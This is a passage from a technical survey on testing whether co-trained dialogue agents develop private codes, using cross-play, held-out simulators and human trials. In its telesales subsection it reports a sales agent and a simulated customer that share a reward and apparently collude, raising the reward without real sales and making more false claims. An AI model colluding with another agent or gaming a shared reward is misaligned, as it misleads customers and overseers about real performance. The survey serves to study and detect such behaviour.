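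The pattern of scores in the cross-play matrix helps distinguish some of these cases. Sriraman and colleagues treat each row as an agent's profile and group agents with similar profiles. Several blocks of high scores point to rival conventions, while a single low row and column points to one odd run. The method requires the number of groups in advance, and because it uses only scores, it cannot distinguish differences in language from differences in driving habits. Translating the agents' messages with a dictionary is a partial check. If this restores the score, the codes were incompatible, but if it does not, both explanations remain possible.

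### Success without a common language

Training each agent with many partners is a common remedy for private codes. An agent can succeed with all of those partners even if they do not share a language, because a listener can learn several codes at once.

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, measure agreement directly. Their "population coherence" is the probability that two agents chosen at random use the same word for the same item in the same scene. If *u* is the number of agents that use a given word and *N* is the number of agents, then

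coherence = sum of *u*(*u* − 1) over all words ÷ *N*(*N* − 1).

If seven of ten agents use one word and three use another, coherence is (42 + 6) ÷ 90, or 53%.

Toquebiau and colleagues trained two populations of ten agents to play a reference game with photographs of faces, using invented single-symbol words. In one population, every agent both spoke and listened, and listeners also practised imitating the speaker. In the other, five agents only spoke and five only listened. Both populations reached 95% success, but coherence was 74% in the first and 16% in the second, where the listeners had learned a separate vocabulary for each speaker.

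A new agent takes longer to learn a less uniform language. In a further experiment, on colours, a new listener needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the language of populations trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 where strong imitation had made the language more uniform.

*From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) contains a proof that seems to show the opposite. If three or more agents train in mixed pairs and every pair scores nearly perfectly, any two of the agents must have similar languages. But the proof assumes that two agents can coordinate well only if their languages are compatible. The five listeners each coped with five vocabularies without needing compatible languages.

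Exact agreement is too strict a measure for agents that write sentences. "Inside or outside?" and "Would you like to sit on the terrace?" share no words, but any customer understands both. A tester must compare what the sentences mean, which is much harder than counting symbols.

### Runs that share a starting model

The agents described so far in this section communicated through invented symbols or card hints, or sent no messages. None used a human language, and most of their networks started with random parameters. A dialogue agent usually starts as a pretrained language model, and every training run starts from the same one.

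The closest test of such a shared start comes from driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes NOMAD, a system whose driving policy first imitates human drivers in one city, such as Boston, and then practises with copies of itself on a map of another, such as Singapore. Training penalises the policy for moving far from the original. The researchers trained it with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings at dozens of checkpoints. Average success with partners from other seeds never differed by more than half a percentage point from success with partners from the same seed. At the best checkpoint in Singapore, both were 94.3%.

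The researchers credit the shared starting policy and the penalty. This is plausible, but these pairings can't separate the effects of those two factors from the effect of the task, since a road map already settles much of what drivers need to agree on.

Agreement between training runs does not rule out a habit that every run learned. When a single NOMAD car drove among recordings of human traffic, it reached its goal less often. The researchers attributed this to the loss of conventions, such as merging on the assumption that the other car will give way. The drop is only weak evidence of a shared habit, because recorded cars can't react and a live driver might have given way, but the comparison between seeds showed no sign of one.

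Starting every run from the same pretrained models can hide a private code, as a change to the booking example from the first section shows. In the original example, "The usual table?" was useless at first, and whether "Yes" came to mean the terrace or inside depended on a lucky booking. Suppose instead that the pretrained simulator is already slightly more likely to answer "Yes" when its goal is the terrace, and the pretrained agent is slightly more likely to book the terrace after a "Yes". Both differences in the formula, *p* − *q* and *a* − *b*, then start just above zero, and training tends to increase them in every run.

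Let *r* be the share of runs in which "Yes" comes to mean the terrace. In the remaining runs it means inside. Two independent runs agree with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)²,

and this is also the average cross-play score, since a matching pair gets every table right and a mismatched one gets every table wrong. If *r* is 0.5, the average is 50%. If *r* is 0.9, it is 82%, and if *r* is 1, it is 100% and the drop has vanished. A human caller who says "Yes" out of politeness is no better off in the last case than in the first.

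A shared starting point can also keep every run close to ordinary English, as developers hope. The cross-play score is high in that case too, so a high score alone could mean either ordinary English or a private code shared by all the runs. A large drop in score when agents from different runs are paired is therefore more informative than a small one.

In Hanabi, the downloaded agent, which did not start from a pretrained model, scored 20.99 with partners from other seeds but averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. Some of the difference may be due to skill, since the club members were not experts and there is no score for two of them playing together. Even so, the agent's score with partners from other seeds would have been a poor guide to its score with the club members.

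### How little is known about language models

Few, if any, seed-swap results have been published for co-trained language-model dialogue agents. Tests with unfamiliar simulators are easier to find. *MIMESIS* used nine, though its own simulator stays frozen while the agent trains. Nobody yet knows whether two co-training runs that start from the same language model typically develop the same private phrases, different ones or none.

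*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from language models that can see images and apparently had no joint training. Pairs of models played a reference game over many rounds, as pairs of people had done. People took about five turns to identify an item at first and about two by the middle of the game, as they settled on short names. The models took about two turns throughout because they described the item exhaustively every time. The models succeeded in 95.0% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for people, and failed more often as the game went on.

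So these models did not develop private shorthand just by talking to each other. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, which directly rewards a pair for any shorthand that works, but the study's control could still be useful there. It compares the wording of real partners with that of artificial pairs, made up of players who never met. If the artificial pairs are just as similar, the shared wording did not come from the partnership. A tester with only saved conversations could likewise check whether an agent's wording is closer to its own simulator's than to that of a simulator from another run.

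### What to change between runs

Changing the seed, the obvious way to vary training runs, has less effect on a language model than on a small network. A small network usually starts from random parameters, so a new seed gives it a different starting point. With a pretrained model, the seed mainly affects the order of the practice tasks and the words the models happen to sample. If two runs differ only in these ways, agreement between them is weak evidence that the agent speaks plainly.

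If a training program sets task order separately from the other random choices, a tester should change both between runs. This requires nothing extra, and private meanings can depend on which goals come up early. Keeping the order fixed is useful only for finding out which source of randomness produced a code.

Starting the second run from a different base model is a stronger test, because the agents can no longer share a tendency peculiar to the first model. The results are harder to interpret because the new partner also differs in skill and style, as with the mixed network designs in Hanabi. This makes the comparison with the initial agents, described in the previous section, essential. The two models may still share some tendencies, since developers train them on much of the same text.

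Earlier checkpoints, which are versions of the simulator saved during the same run, take almost no extra compute to obtain. They can't show whether another run would settle on a different code, and a low score with an early checkpoint may only mean that the中 partner was incompetent. In Chauhan and Bera's experiment, the aircraft used a single symbol for roughly the first 2 million training steps, so no vehicle could have learned anything from it. Checkpoints can help show when the pair's communication changed. If the finished agent scores 92% with every simulator saved after step 3,000 and 78% with every earlier one, something changed between the pair at around that step, and the tester knows which conversations to read.

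## Testing with simulators the agent never met

Simulators from other training runs usually start from the same language model as the agent's own simulator, so they may have picked up the same private meanings. A simulator from outside the training process is less likely to share them. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues proposed cross-model evaluation, which tests a dialogue system with a simulated user other than the one it trained with. Shi, Qian and colleagues ran a large version of this test in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019). They wrote that the method was meant to be a cheaper way to compare simulators than human trials.

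### Six systems and six simulated customers

Shi and colleagues built six simulated customers for a restaurant-booking task and trained one system with each. Three followed hand-written rules for what to ask next, and the other three learned their behaviour from recorded dialogues. Some phrased their requests by filling in templates, some by retrieving sentences that people had written, and some by generating new sentences with a neural network. The customer called "learned, end to end" below used a single network for everything.

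Each of the 36 pairings then held 200 conversations. In a separate trial, 100 people per system tried to achieve a set goal and reported whether the system had solved their problem. "Yes" counted as 1, "partially solved" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The table shows, in percent, the success rates with each simulated customer and the average of the human answers.

| System trained with | Rules, templates | Rules, retrieved | Rules, generated | Learned, templates | Learned, retrieved | Learned, end to end | People |
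|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5 | 54.0 | 72.5 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Rules, retrieved | 96.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| Rules, generated | 79.0 | 78.5 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| Learned, templates | 30.5 | 23.0 | 35.5 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| Learned, retrieved | 30.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 82.3 |
| Learned, end to end | 20.0 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 77.0 | 60.7 |

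The systems averaged 92% with their own simulators and 67% with the others. None of this 25-point drop can come from the systems developing a private language, because the simulators stayed fixed during training and the systems did not write their own sentences. They chose one of six moves, such as asking what kind of restaurant the customer wanted, and hand-written templates turned each move into a sentence.

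The fall from 97.5% to 54.0% in the first row has to do with the customer's language, not the system's. Both customers followed the same rules, but one used templates with a vocabulary of 180 words and the other used sentences from real dialogues with a vocabulary of 383. The system had learned to respond to a narrow range of phrasings and did badly with a wider one. A co-trained agent can fail in this way too, so a low score with a new partner may mean that the agent doesn't understand the partner, rather than that the partner doesn't understand the agent.

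The lowest scores, between 20% and 36%, all come from systems that trained with learned customers and were then tested with rule-based ones. Shi and colleagues attribute these scores to the rule-based customers' explicit rule for asking whether there was "anything else". The learned customers had no such rule, so systems that trained with them had little practice in answering. Systems that trained with rule-based customers scored at least 77% with learned ones. Low scores that look like a clash of conventions can therefore come from a single gap in training.

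The ratings in the human column support using unfamiliar simulators to rank systems. The system with the best average over the five simulators it had not trained with (94%) also narrowly came first with people, while the system with the best score on its own simulator (99%) came fifth with people. But the unfamiliar simulators were a poor guide to how highly people would rate each system. The "learned, retrieved" system averaged 50% with those simulators, but people rated it 82%.

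A single held-out simulator could also have given the wrong ranking. The "learned, templates" system beat the "rules, generated" system by one point with the "learned, retrieved" customer, but trailed it by 12 points with people.

### What should differ from training

In *IB-RL*, Wang and colleagues tested their co-trained agents with partners that shared no parameters, prompts or reward rules with the training system. Each of these three separations matters for a different reason, and so does a simulator's training data.

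Testing with a simulator from a different model family avoids the shared starting point that can hide a private code. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models to bargain and tested them with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which come from other developers.

The prompt can supply the context that makes a code readable. Suppose the booking simulator's instructions list seating as the only preference the caller has yet to mention. A capable model will then infer that "The usual table?" is about seating. The held-out simulator's prompt should describe what the caller wants and leave out whatever a caller would not know about the restaurant or the test. For their telesales task, Wang and colleagues also wrote new customer profiles with 40 attributes instead of 28. The additions included hesitations in speech and points the customer finds confusing.

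Simulators built on different models can still share training data. Two that learned from the same chat logs will tend to open conversations in similar ways, so practising with one partly prepares an agent for the other.

Training rewards can distort a test in two ways. A simulator that was rewarded during training for the agent's success has learned to help the agent, and may go along with messages that would puzzle a real customer. And if the language model that graded the agent during training also grades the test, the agent may do well by writing what that model scores highly. The bargaining game doesn't need a language model as grader, because a program can check whether the two players recorded the same deal. For telesales, DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the training conversations, but the test score came from the action that the held-out simulated customer recorded, such as accepting the contact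 request.

It is also worth reading some transcripts before relying on a held-out simulator for a task. *MIMESIS* tested agents with nine unfamiliar user models, and refusals by one of them, Claude Opus 5, distorted the results of a persuasion exercise. A refusal lowers the agent's score for reasons unrelated to its writing.

### A bargaining pair among strangers

The bargaining experiment in *IB-RL* is one of the few tests of co-trained language models with new partners. The table shows how often the larger, 9-billion-parameter models reached a deal. Two of the agents had trained with a frozen partner, while the other two, agent 0 and agent 1, had trained with each other.

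| Agent | Training partner | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with frozen Qwen | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Trained with frozen DeepSeek | 86.4% | 88.4% | (training partner) | 46.2% |
| Co-trained agent 0 | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Co-trained agent 1 | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The co-trained agents lost at most 4.7 points with the held-out models, and agent 0 scored a point higher with DeepSeek than with its own partner. The agent trained with a frozen Qwen model lost 10 points with GLM-5.2 and 30 with DeepSeek. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on which held-out model the tester picks, which is a good reason to use at least two.

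The smaller co-trained models, with 4 billion parameters, are the pair mentioned earlier that reached deals more often with stronger held-out models than with each other. Both agents did so with both held-out models, reaching deals in 59% to 72% of negotiations, compared with 51.7% within the pair.

These results are good evidence against a severe private code in the larger pair. A deal counts only if both players record the same division of the objects, and the held-out models had just the rules of the game and the messages to work from. If "three balls" had come to mean two hats, agreement could not have stayed above 92%.

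Wang and colleagues attribute the 26-point gap in the last column, between the co-trained pair and the agents' own copies, to each agent having adapted to its partner's private conventions. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no training in the game, agreed with its own copy only 75.3% of the time, while GLM-5.2 agreed with its copy 95.2% of the time. An agent can evidently score in the seventies with its own copy without co-training. And if the agents' conventions made them hard to understand, the outsiders should have had trouble too. It seems more likely that the partners had taken on complementary roles, such as one making offers and the other responding, which would leave two copies of the same agent badly matched.

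The agreement rate also conceals a change in what the agents got out of the deals. Agent 1 took 81% of the points available to it when it dealt with its training partner, but 67% with GLM-5.2 and 62% with DeepSeek. These shares cover only the negotiations that ended in a deal, so to find the average result over all negotiations we multiply them by the agreement rate, as Wang and colleagues do:

- with its training partner, 0.974 × 0.811 = 79%
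- with GLM-5.2, 0.929 × 0.673 = 63%
- with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.927 × 0.617 = 57%.

On this measure, agent 1 drops by 16 to 22 points, while its agreement rate drops by less than 5. Agent 0 doesn't drop, scoring 55% with its partner, 56% with GLM-5.2 and 57% with DeepSeek. Most likely, agent 0 had become an easy opponent for agent 1, and the held-out simulators conceded less. That explanation involves only tactics, but the scores alone can't rule out a private signal that told agent 0 when to yield.

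The paper gives no bargaining scores for the models before training, so we can't apply the correction for difficult partners described in an earlier section. Part of agent 1's drop may have occurred simply because any player would score lower after moving from a soft opponent to a hard one.

### Did a shared reward lead to collusion?

In the telesales task, the agent phones someone who has shown interest in a car and asks to add them as a contact on WeChat. GPT-5.5 played the held-out customer in three conversations for each of 500 profiles. The co-trained agent's headline score of 89.6% is the share of profiles for which at least one of the three calls succeeded. At least two calls succeeded for 63.2% of profiles, and all three for 23.8%. The average of these three percentages is the success rate per call, 59%, because each profile is counted once for every successful call. By the same calculation,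 the agent succeeded in 30% of calls before reinforcement learning, and the best agent trained with a frozen customer succeeded in 53%.

In the main experiment, the sales agent's reward depended mostly on the outcome of the call, while the customer's depended on behaving realistically. When Wang and colleagues had both optimise a common reward instead, the share of profiles with at least one success fell from 89.6% to 38.0%, and the rate at which the agent made false claims rose from 8.5% to 23.9%. They conclude that the pair had developed "collusive conventions", patterns that raised the shared reward without achieving real sales.

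The theory predicts this result. In the booking example, a private meaning for "Yes" spreads because it benefits both sides, and a common reward creates the same incentive here. But the comparison includes results only with the held-out customer. Collusion means that the two did well *together* in ways that fail with other partners, so showing it also requires the reward that the pair earned in its own conversations and some evidence of what the conventions were.

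At least two other explanations fit the same numbers. First, the customer may have become too easy to persuade. If it earns a reward whenever the agent makes a sale, it can learn to accept any request, and the agent then has no reason to keep its sales skills or stick to the facts. The increase in false claims fits this explanation rather well. The two would be colluding in a sense, but they would do it in plain language, so anyone reading the transcripts could see it.

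The training may also have failed in a more ordinary way. Another version kept the two rewards separate but pooled both roles' scores when calculating whether a conversation had gone better than average. This made the learning signal less clear without giving the pair a common goal, and success fell 11 points to 78.8%. When the researchers removed the measures that kept joint training stable, the agent's messages decayed into repetitive templates after about 25 rounds. The agent with the shared reward ended up well below the 62.8% it had scored before reinforcement learning, so it had lost abilities it started with. A private code, a customer that gave in too easily, or a failed training run could each explain that loss.

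Pairing the original sales agent with the customer from the shared-reward run would help decide between the two explanations. If that customer accepts requests from the original agent too, it is too easy to persuade. If it accepts them only from the agent it trained with, the two share something specific to their pairing, and the next step is to look at their messages.

Wang and colleagues had two people read 200 calls with the held-out customer and judge, from the words alone, whether the customer had agreed to the request. Each reader's judgments matched the customer's recorded action in 92% of calls. The same check would be more revealing on calls between the trained pair. If the customer kept recording its consent where readers could find none in the text, the pair would almost certainly be giving words private meanings.

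### How much is lost without any co-training

An agent can come to depend on a simulator even if the simulator never changes, so testers need to know how large a drop in performance to expect from this dependence alone. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. The simulators were frozen, so the assistant and simulator could not develop a new code for communicating.

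The simplest simulator was a language model told to play a user with a given aim, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. Most earlier work had used this kind of role-player. The simulator at the other end of the range was the same language model after the researchers had trained it further on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. After each conversation of up to five exchanges, two other language models graded the assistant, and the paper puts the grades on a scale of 0 to 100.

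The assistant trained with the role-player scored 88.5 with it and 72.9 with the simulator fitted to human data, a drop of 15.6 points. Part of this drop occurred because the fitted simulator was harder to work with: it withheld information and made ambiguous requests. The untrained assistant also scored lower with the fitted simulator, at 60.9 compared with 68.5 with the role-player, a difference of 7.6 points. Training accounts for the remaining 8.0 points of the trained assistant's drop.

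Comparing gains gives the same result. Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20.0 points (from 68.5 to 88.5) and its score with the fitted simulator by 12.0 (from 60.9 to 72.9), so 8 of the 20 points did not transfer to the fitted simulator. The table includes a third simulator, which the researchers fitted to WildChat conversations from a different period and with different chatbots.

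| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-player | Gain | Trained with fitted simulator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 20.0 | 88.7 | 20.2 |
| Fitted to human data | 60.9 | 72.9 | 12.0 | 82.5 | 21.6 |
| Fitted to other human data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 11.9 | 82.8 | 21.7 |

The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored no lower when tested with the other simulators. With the role-player, it even scored slightly higher than the assistant that had trained with the role-player. The second assistant had therefore learned less, because its training partner set easier problems, and had not gained a skill that helped only with that partner.

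An intermediate simulator shows why overlapping training data matters. It opened each conversation with a real user's first message from WildChat and then continued as a role-player. The assistant trained with it gained 23.5 points when tested with that same simulator. Of those points, 6.2 failed to transfer to the first fitted simulator and 9.9 failed to transfer to the one fitted to the other data. The first fitted simulator had also learned from WildChat, so it was probably more familiar to the assistant than it seemed.

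As conversations with the fitted simulator went on, this intermediate assistant fell further behind the assistant that had trained with real users' language, but with its own role-player the gap stayed about the same at every length. A test that stops after one or two exchanges could miss most of the difference.

Suh and colleagues then had 283 people compare three of the assistants. Each participant chose a writing task, such as a blog post about taking up a language, and worked on it for at least five turns. At every turn, two unnamed assistants replied side by side, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Participants made at least 450 such choices for each pair of assistants.

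People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player over the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so that training had no detectable effect on their preference. They preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Their comments often described the assistant trained with the role-player as stiff and full of bullet points.

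The ranking matches the one from tests with unfamiliar simulators, and the researchers suggest using such tests as a practical substitute for human trials. The match is imperfect, however, because 12 of the 20 points the assistant gained with its role-player transferred to the fitted simulator, but people noticed no improvement.

The graders may account for some of this. The same two models graded the training and these tests, so the assistant could have learned to write in a way that they rated highly. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the researchers used three different models to check each reply against a list of requirements. The role-player's assistant met 53.6% of them, only 2.5 points more than the untrained assistant's 51.1%. The fitted simulator's assistant met 61.5%. WildBench tests one reply at a time and the human trial covered only writing, so neither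 directly tests the 12 points. A full held-out test would need new graders as well as a new simulator.

Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind their best role-player with newer and larger ones, but the resulting assistants were not significantly better. A larger model did help when it had been fitted to human data. *MIMESIS* reports a similar result. Its simulator also learned from human conversations, and agents that trained with it averaged 29.5 across eight tasks and nine unfamiliar users, compared with 26.1 for agents that trained with GPT-5.5. The advantage ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points across the nine users.

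### Simulated customers are easier than real ones

Most held-out simulators are general-purpose language models instructed to play a customer. The best evidence of how they compare with people comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes airline bookings or handles shop orders, and a program checks whether the database ends in the right state. According to *MIMESIS*, a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three frontier models played the user.

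That gap of about 20 points may be an overestimate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports the same human figure, 63.6%, for an agent based on the older GPT-5.2. If both papers use the same human conversations, some of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers. The older comparison used GPT-5.2 as the agent for both human and simulated users, and its highest score with a simulated user was 77.8%. That 14-point gap is still as large as many of the drops a tester would want to interpret.

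The transcripts show where the extra success comes from. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human participant answered a request for name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave details only when the agent asked for them, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences, confirmed each point, and finished in three turns. Simulated users were also less likely to become accusatory when things went wrong, and often suggested another way to proceed.

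Choosing a weaker model doesn't produce a more realistic customer. In *MIMESIS*, when two small pretrained models played the customer, the agent's success fell to about 15 points below its level with human customers. Instructions don't easily fix the problem either. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested instructions that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its overall likeness to human users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the paper's 100-point index.

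Simulators trained on human conversations come closer to matching human users. One measure groups the tasks by difficulty and averages the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. That gap was 18.8 percentage points with GPT-5.5 as the simulator and 6.9 with the larger version of *MIMESIS*. Separate groups of people differed by about 8 points.

Even the success rule can give a different result from the customer's own judgment. Participants in the τ-bench study also judged whether the agent had completed their task, and they said that 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failures were successful. The program requires an exact match with one expected database state, so it can miss other valid ways of resolving a request. Participants also considered a third of the program's successes to be failures or only partly successful. A drop in the automatic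 score therefore does not exactly measure the drop in the number of customers who got what they wanted.

### When the stranger reads too well

In a test for private language, a simulator's reading skill is a bigger problem than its patience. Suppose the booking agent's English has shrunk to "4 fri terr y/n". A frontier model will probably recognise this as a question about a table for four on the terrace on Friday and answer it, but some callers would not. The held-out score then stays high even though the agent has become harder for people to follow.

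Matching a simulator's success rate to the human one does not solve this problem. The τ-bench studies used agents that wrote ordinary English, so the match shows only that the simulator makes such an agent's work about as hard as people do. Nobody has measured whether "The usual table?" would confuse the simulators discussed here as much as it would confuse a person.

Simulated users also tend not to show confusion. In the trial with GPT-5-mini, people asked the agent for clarification (e.g. "what do you mean?") in 0.8% of their turns, while the simulator with its standard instructions never did. A simulated customer that guesses what the agent means instead of asking will sometimes guess right, but its conversations will look smooth even when it guesses wrong.

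A tester can make confusion more visible by instructing the held-out simulator to ask for clarification whenever a message is unclear, and comparing how often it does so with the co-trained agent and with the initial agent. An increase is worth investigating even if the success rate is unchanged. The tester can also show the held-out model the agent's message without the conversation or the customer's goal and ask what it means. A strong model could otherwise use that context to work out an unclear message. Both methods provide weaker evidence than a trial with people, but they are inexpensive.

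### Telling bad tactics from private wording

A drop with a held-out simulator can come from private wording or, as an earlier section explained, from tactics that suited only the old partner. Shi and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both used frozen simulators, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments the systems could not choose their own wording. The experiments still produced drops of up to 76 points in single pairings and a loss of 8 points out of 20 after correction for difficulty. A drop of that size in a co-trained agent therefore does not prove that it uses a private code.

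The developer could train a control agent from the same starting point and for the same time, but with a frozen simulator. This agent can pick up bad tactics, but it can't develop new private wording with a partner that never learns. If the co-trained agent loses 15 points of its gain with held-out simulators and the control loses 8, co-training may have caused the extra 7-point loss through private wording.

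*IB-RL* includes such controls for the bargaining game, but not scores for the untrained models. The agent trained with a frozen Qwen model lost 10 and 30 points with the two held-out models, while the co-trained agents' results ranged from a 1-point gain to a 5-point loss. Because the co-trained agents lost less, widespread private wording is unlikely. Some could still be present, since training with a changing partner also discourages narrow tactics, and that benefit could outweigh a small loss of clarity.

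The control measures how much extra was lost but does not identify the words responsible. To identify them, a tester has to change the agent's wording while keeping its strategy the same, for instance by paraphrasing its messages before the partner reads them.

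## Testing with human partners

A strong language model can often decode shorthand that would puzzle a person, so a co-trained agent that scores well with held-out simulators may still be hard for people to follow. Testers can only find out by having people talk to the agent. But people adapt to whoever they are talking to, and a participant who works out an unclear message without saying it was unclear makes the agent look clearer than it is.

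### Setting up the trial

A trial of the booking agent could run as follows.

1. Recruit people who have never used the agent or read its transcripts. The developers' colleagues are convenient but unsuitable, because anyone who has read a hundred bookings already knows what "The usual table?" means.
2. Connect each participant, through the same chat window, to the co-trained agent, to the initial agent, or to a person doing the clerk's job. Tell participants that some partners are programs and some are people, but not which.
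3. Give each participant a card with a booking goal of the same kind as in training but absent from it. Symbols on the card (a parasol for the terrace, say) stop people from copying out its wording.
4. Score the booking with the rule that produced the in-pair score. Before revealing the result, ask participants what they think they have booked.
5. Keep every conversation, including those that participants abandon.

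Hiding the partner's identity matters because people talk differently to machines. In picture-naming games, people copy a partner's words more when they believe the partner is a computer, and more still when they believe it is a less capable one. Asking participants what they think they booked can directly expose a private meaning. For example, a caller who said "Yes" to be polite may expect a table inside when the record shows one on the terrace.

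The initial agent and the human clerk are the controls. Suppose the co-trained agent scores 92% with its own simulator and 66% with people. Careless participants or confusing cards could explain the drop, but both are unlikely if the human clerk scores 94% with the same participants. Comparison with the initial agent shows what co-training changed. In the example from an earlier section, the initial agent scored 70% with the original simulator. If it scores 68% with people, co-training has raised the agent's score with its simulator partner by 22 points and lowered its score with people by 2.

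### How participants cover for the agent

A caller who makes ten bookings can learn the agent's habits. Suppose she has a 50% chance of getting the right table on her first call, and learns from that call that "The usual table?" refers to the terrace. Her expected score over the ten calls is (0.5 + 9) ÷ 10 = 95%, but the next new caller's expected score on a first call is still 50%.

People can learn a partner's shorthand within a single game. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe photographs in a repeated reference game, where the same four pictures come up five times each. Training favoured the shortest description that a simulated listener understood. They then recruited 65 people to take the listener's place. Participants clicked on the picture they thought the model meant,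 then saw the right answer. Over a game, the model's messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by 16%.

The researchers wanted the model to behave like this, and the skill is useful. In a test for private language, though, the same learning would hide a drop in comprehension, because only the first description of each picture shows what a newcomer understands.

Participants can also ask what a phrase means. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) found that human partners repair, expand or replace a phrase until both accept it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) give the example of a listener who checks a description with "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?" If a caller asks "What do you mean, usual?", the agent may reply with a plain question about the terrace, and the booking then succeeds. The success rate doesn't show this trouble, but the number of clarification requests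 and the number of turns do. As with simulators, the tester should compare these counts with the initial agent's, and here also with the human clerk's.

These counts are also useful when the booking fails. If the training simulator never asked for clarification, the agent has had no practice giving it and may just repeat the phrase that caused the problem.

Response time is another sign of difficulty. Vaduguru and colleagues timed how long people took to click after a description appeared. By the last repetition of a picture, people responded faster to the model that had learned to shorten its messages than to models that had not. Part of the difference must be that shorter messages take less time to read, so a fair comparison of clarity needs messages of similar length.

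Finally, the correction for chance accounts for blind guessing, but on an easy task people can also guess correctly from a message that tells them very little. In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, one human speaker chose a caption for the target without seeing the other picture. The human listener still picked correctly 92% of the time when the two pictures were clearly different, compared with 81% when they were similar. A tester who uses only easy items will find almost any agent understandable.

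Mixing the systems within a session gives participants less practice with each one and lets researchers compare the same person's results across systems. Vaduguru and colleagues had every participant play one game with their model and one with a comparison model, in random order and with different pictures. Random order is necessary because a participant who has just struggled with one agent may be more careful with the next.

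A trial should report the score for first encounters separately from the score for later ones. Each participant has only one first encounter with each system, so collecting 400 of them per system takes 400 people, which is expensive. A cheaper trial can have each participant make several bookings, then report separate scores for first bookings, second bookings, and so on. If the co-trained agent starts well below the initial agent and catches up by the fifth booking, people are learning its language.

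### The picture game with three listeners

Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) still report the fullest human results for jointly trained speakers. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but the study has nearly all the comparisons a tester would want. The pictures came from a collection of 10,000 cartoon scenes, each with about six human-written captions. The human trial used the difficult pairs, in which the target and the other picture looked alike.

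The speakers differed in how much English they learned and in what the game could change:

- The speaker with an invented code learned from the game alone. It had 100 symbols with no prior meaning and sent ten per message.
- The captioning speaker learned to describe single pictures from the human captions, and the game never changed it. It did not see the other picture, so it could not choose details that told the two apart.
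- The fine-tuned speakers started as captioning models, and rewards from the game then altered their parameters. One version carried a penalty for moving away from the original model.
- The multi-task speakers learned captioning and the game at the same time. In one version, captioning had a tenth of the game's weight, and in the other the two had equal weight.
- The rerankers kept the captioning model frozen. It wrote 20 candidate captions, and a separate component learned from the game which one to send.

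The simpler reranker learned a score for how well a caption suited the pair of pictures. The noisy-channel reranker learned to predict the listener's choice. For a candidate caption *s*, its score was proportional to

P(target | *s*, both pictures) × P(*s* | target picture).

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the target after reading *s*. The second is the captioning model's probability for *s*, which favours captions that a person might write about that picture.

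Each speaker had three kinds of listener: the network that had trained with it, a fixed network trained on human captions chosen to distinguish the pictures, and people, who gave 400 judgements per speaker. The fixed network was the same for every speaker. The table shows how often each listener picked the right picture, how much accuracy dropped from the speaker's own listener to people, and what share of the accuracy above chance was lost (chance is 50% with two pictures).

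| Speaker | Own listener | Fixed listener | People | Drop (points) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98% | not tested | 50% | 48 | 100% |
| Captioning only | 77% | 73% | 78% | −1 | −4% |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% | 20 | 63% |
| Fine-tuned, with penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | 10 | 34% |
| Multi-task, low captioning weight | 94% | 71% | 71% | 23 | 52% |
| Multi-task, equal weights | 90% | 69% | 69% | 21 | 53% |
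| Simpler reranker | 92% | 81% | 81% | 11 | 26% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 84% | 86% | −3 | −9% |

For the multi-task speaker with the low captioning weight, the corrected drop is 23 ÷ (94 − 50) = 52%, so people missed just over half of what it could convey to its own listener. The correction also changes how some speakers compare. The fine-tuned speaker with the penalty has a slightly smaller drop than the simpler reranker (10 points against 11), but it lost a larger share because its score with its own listener was closer to 50.

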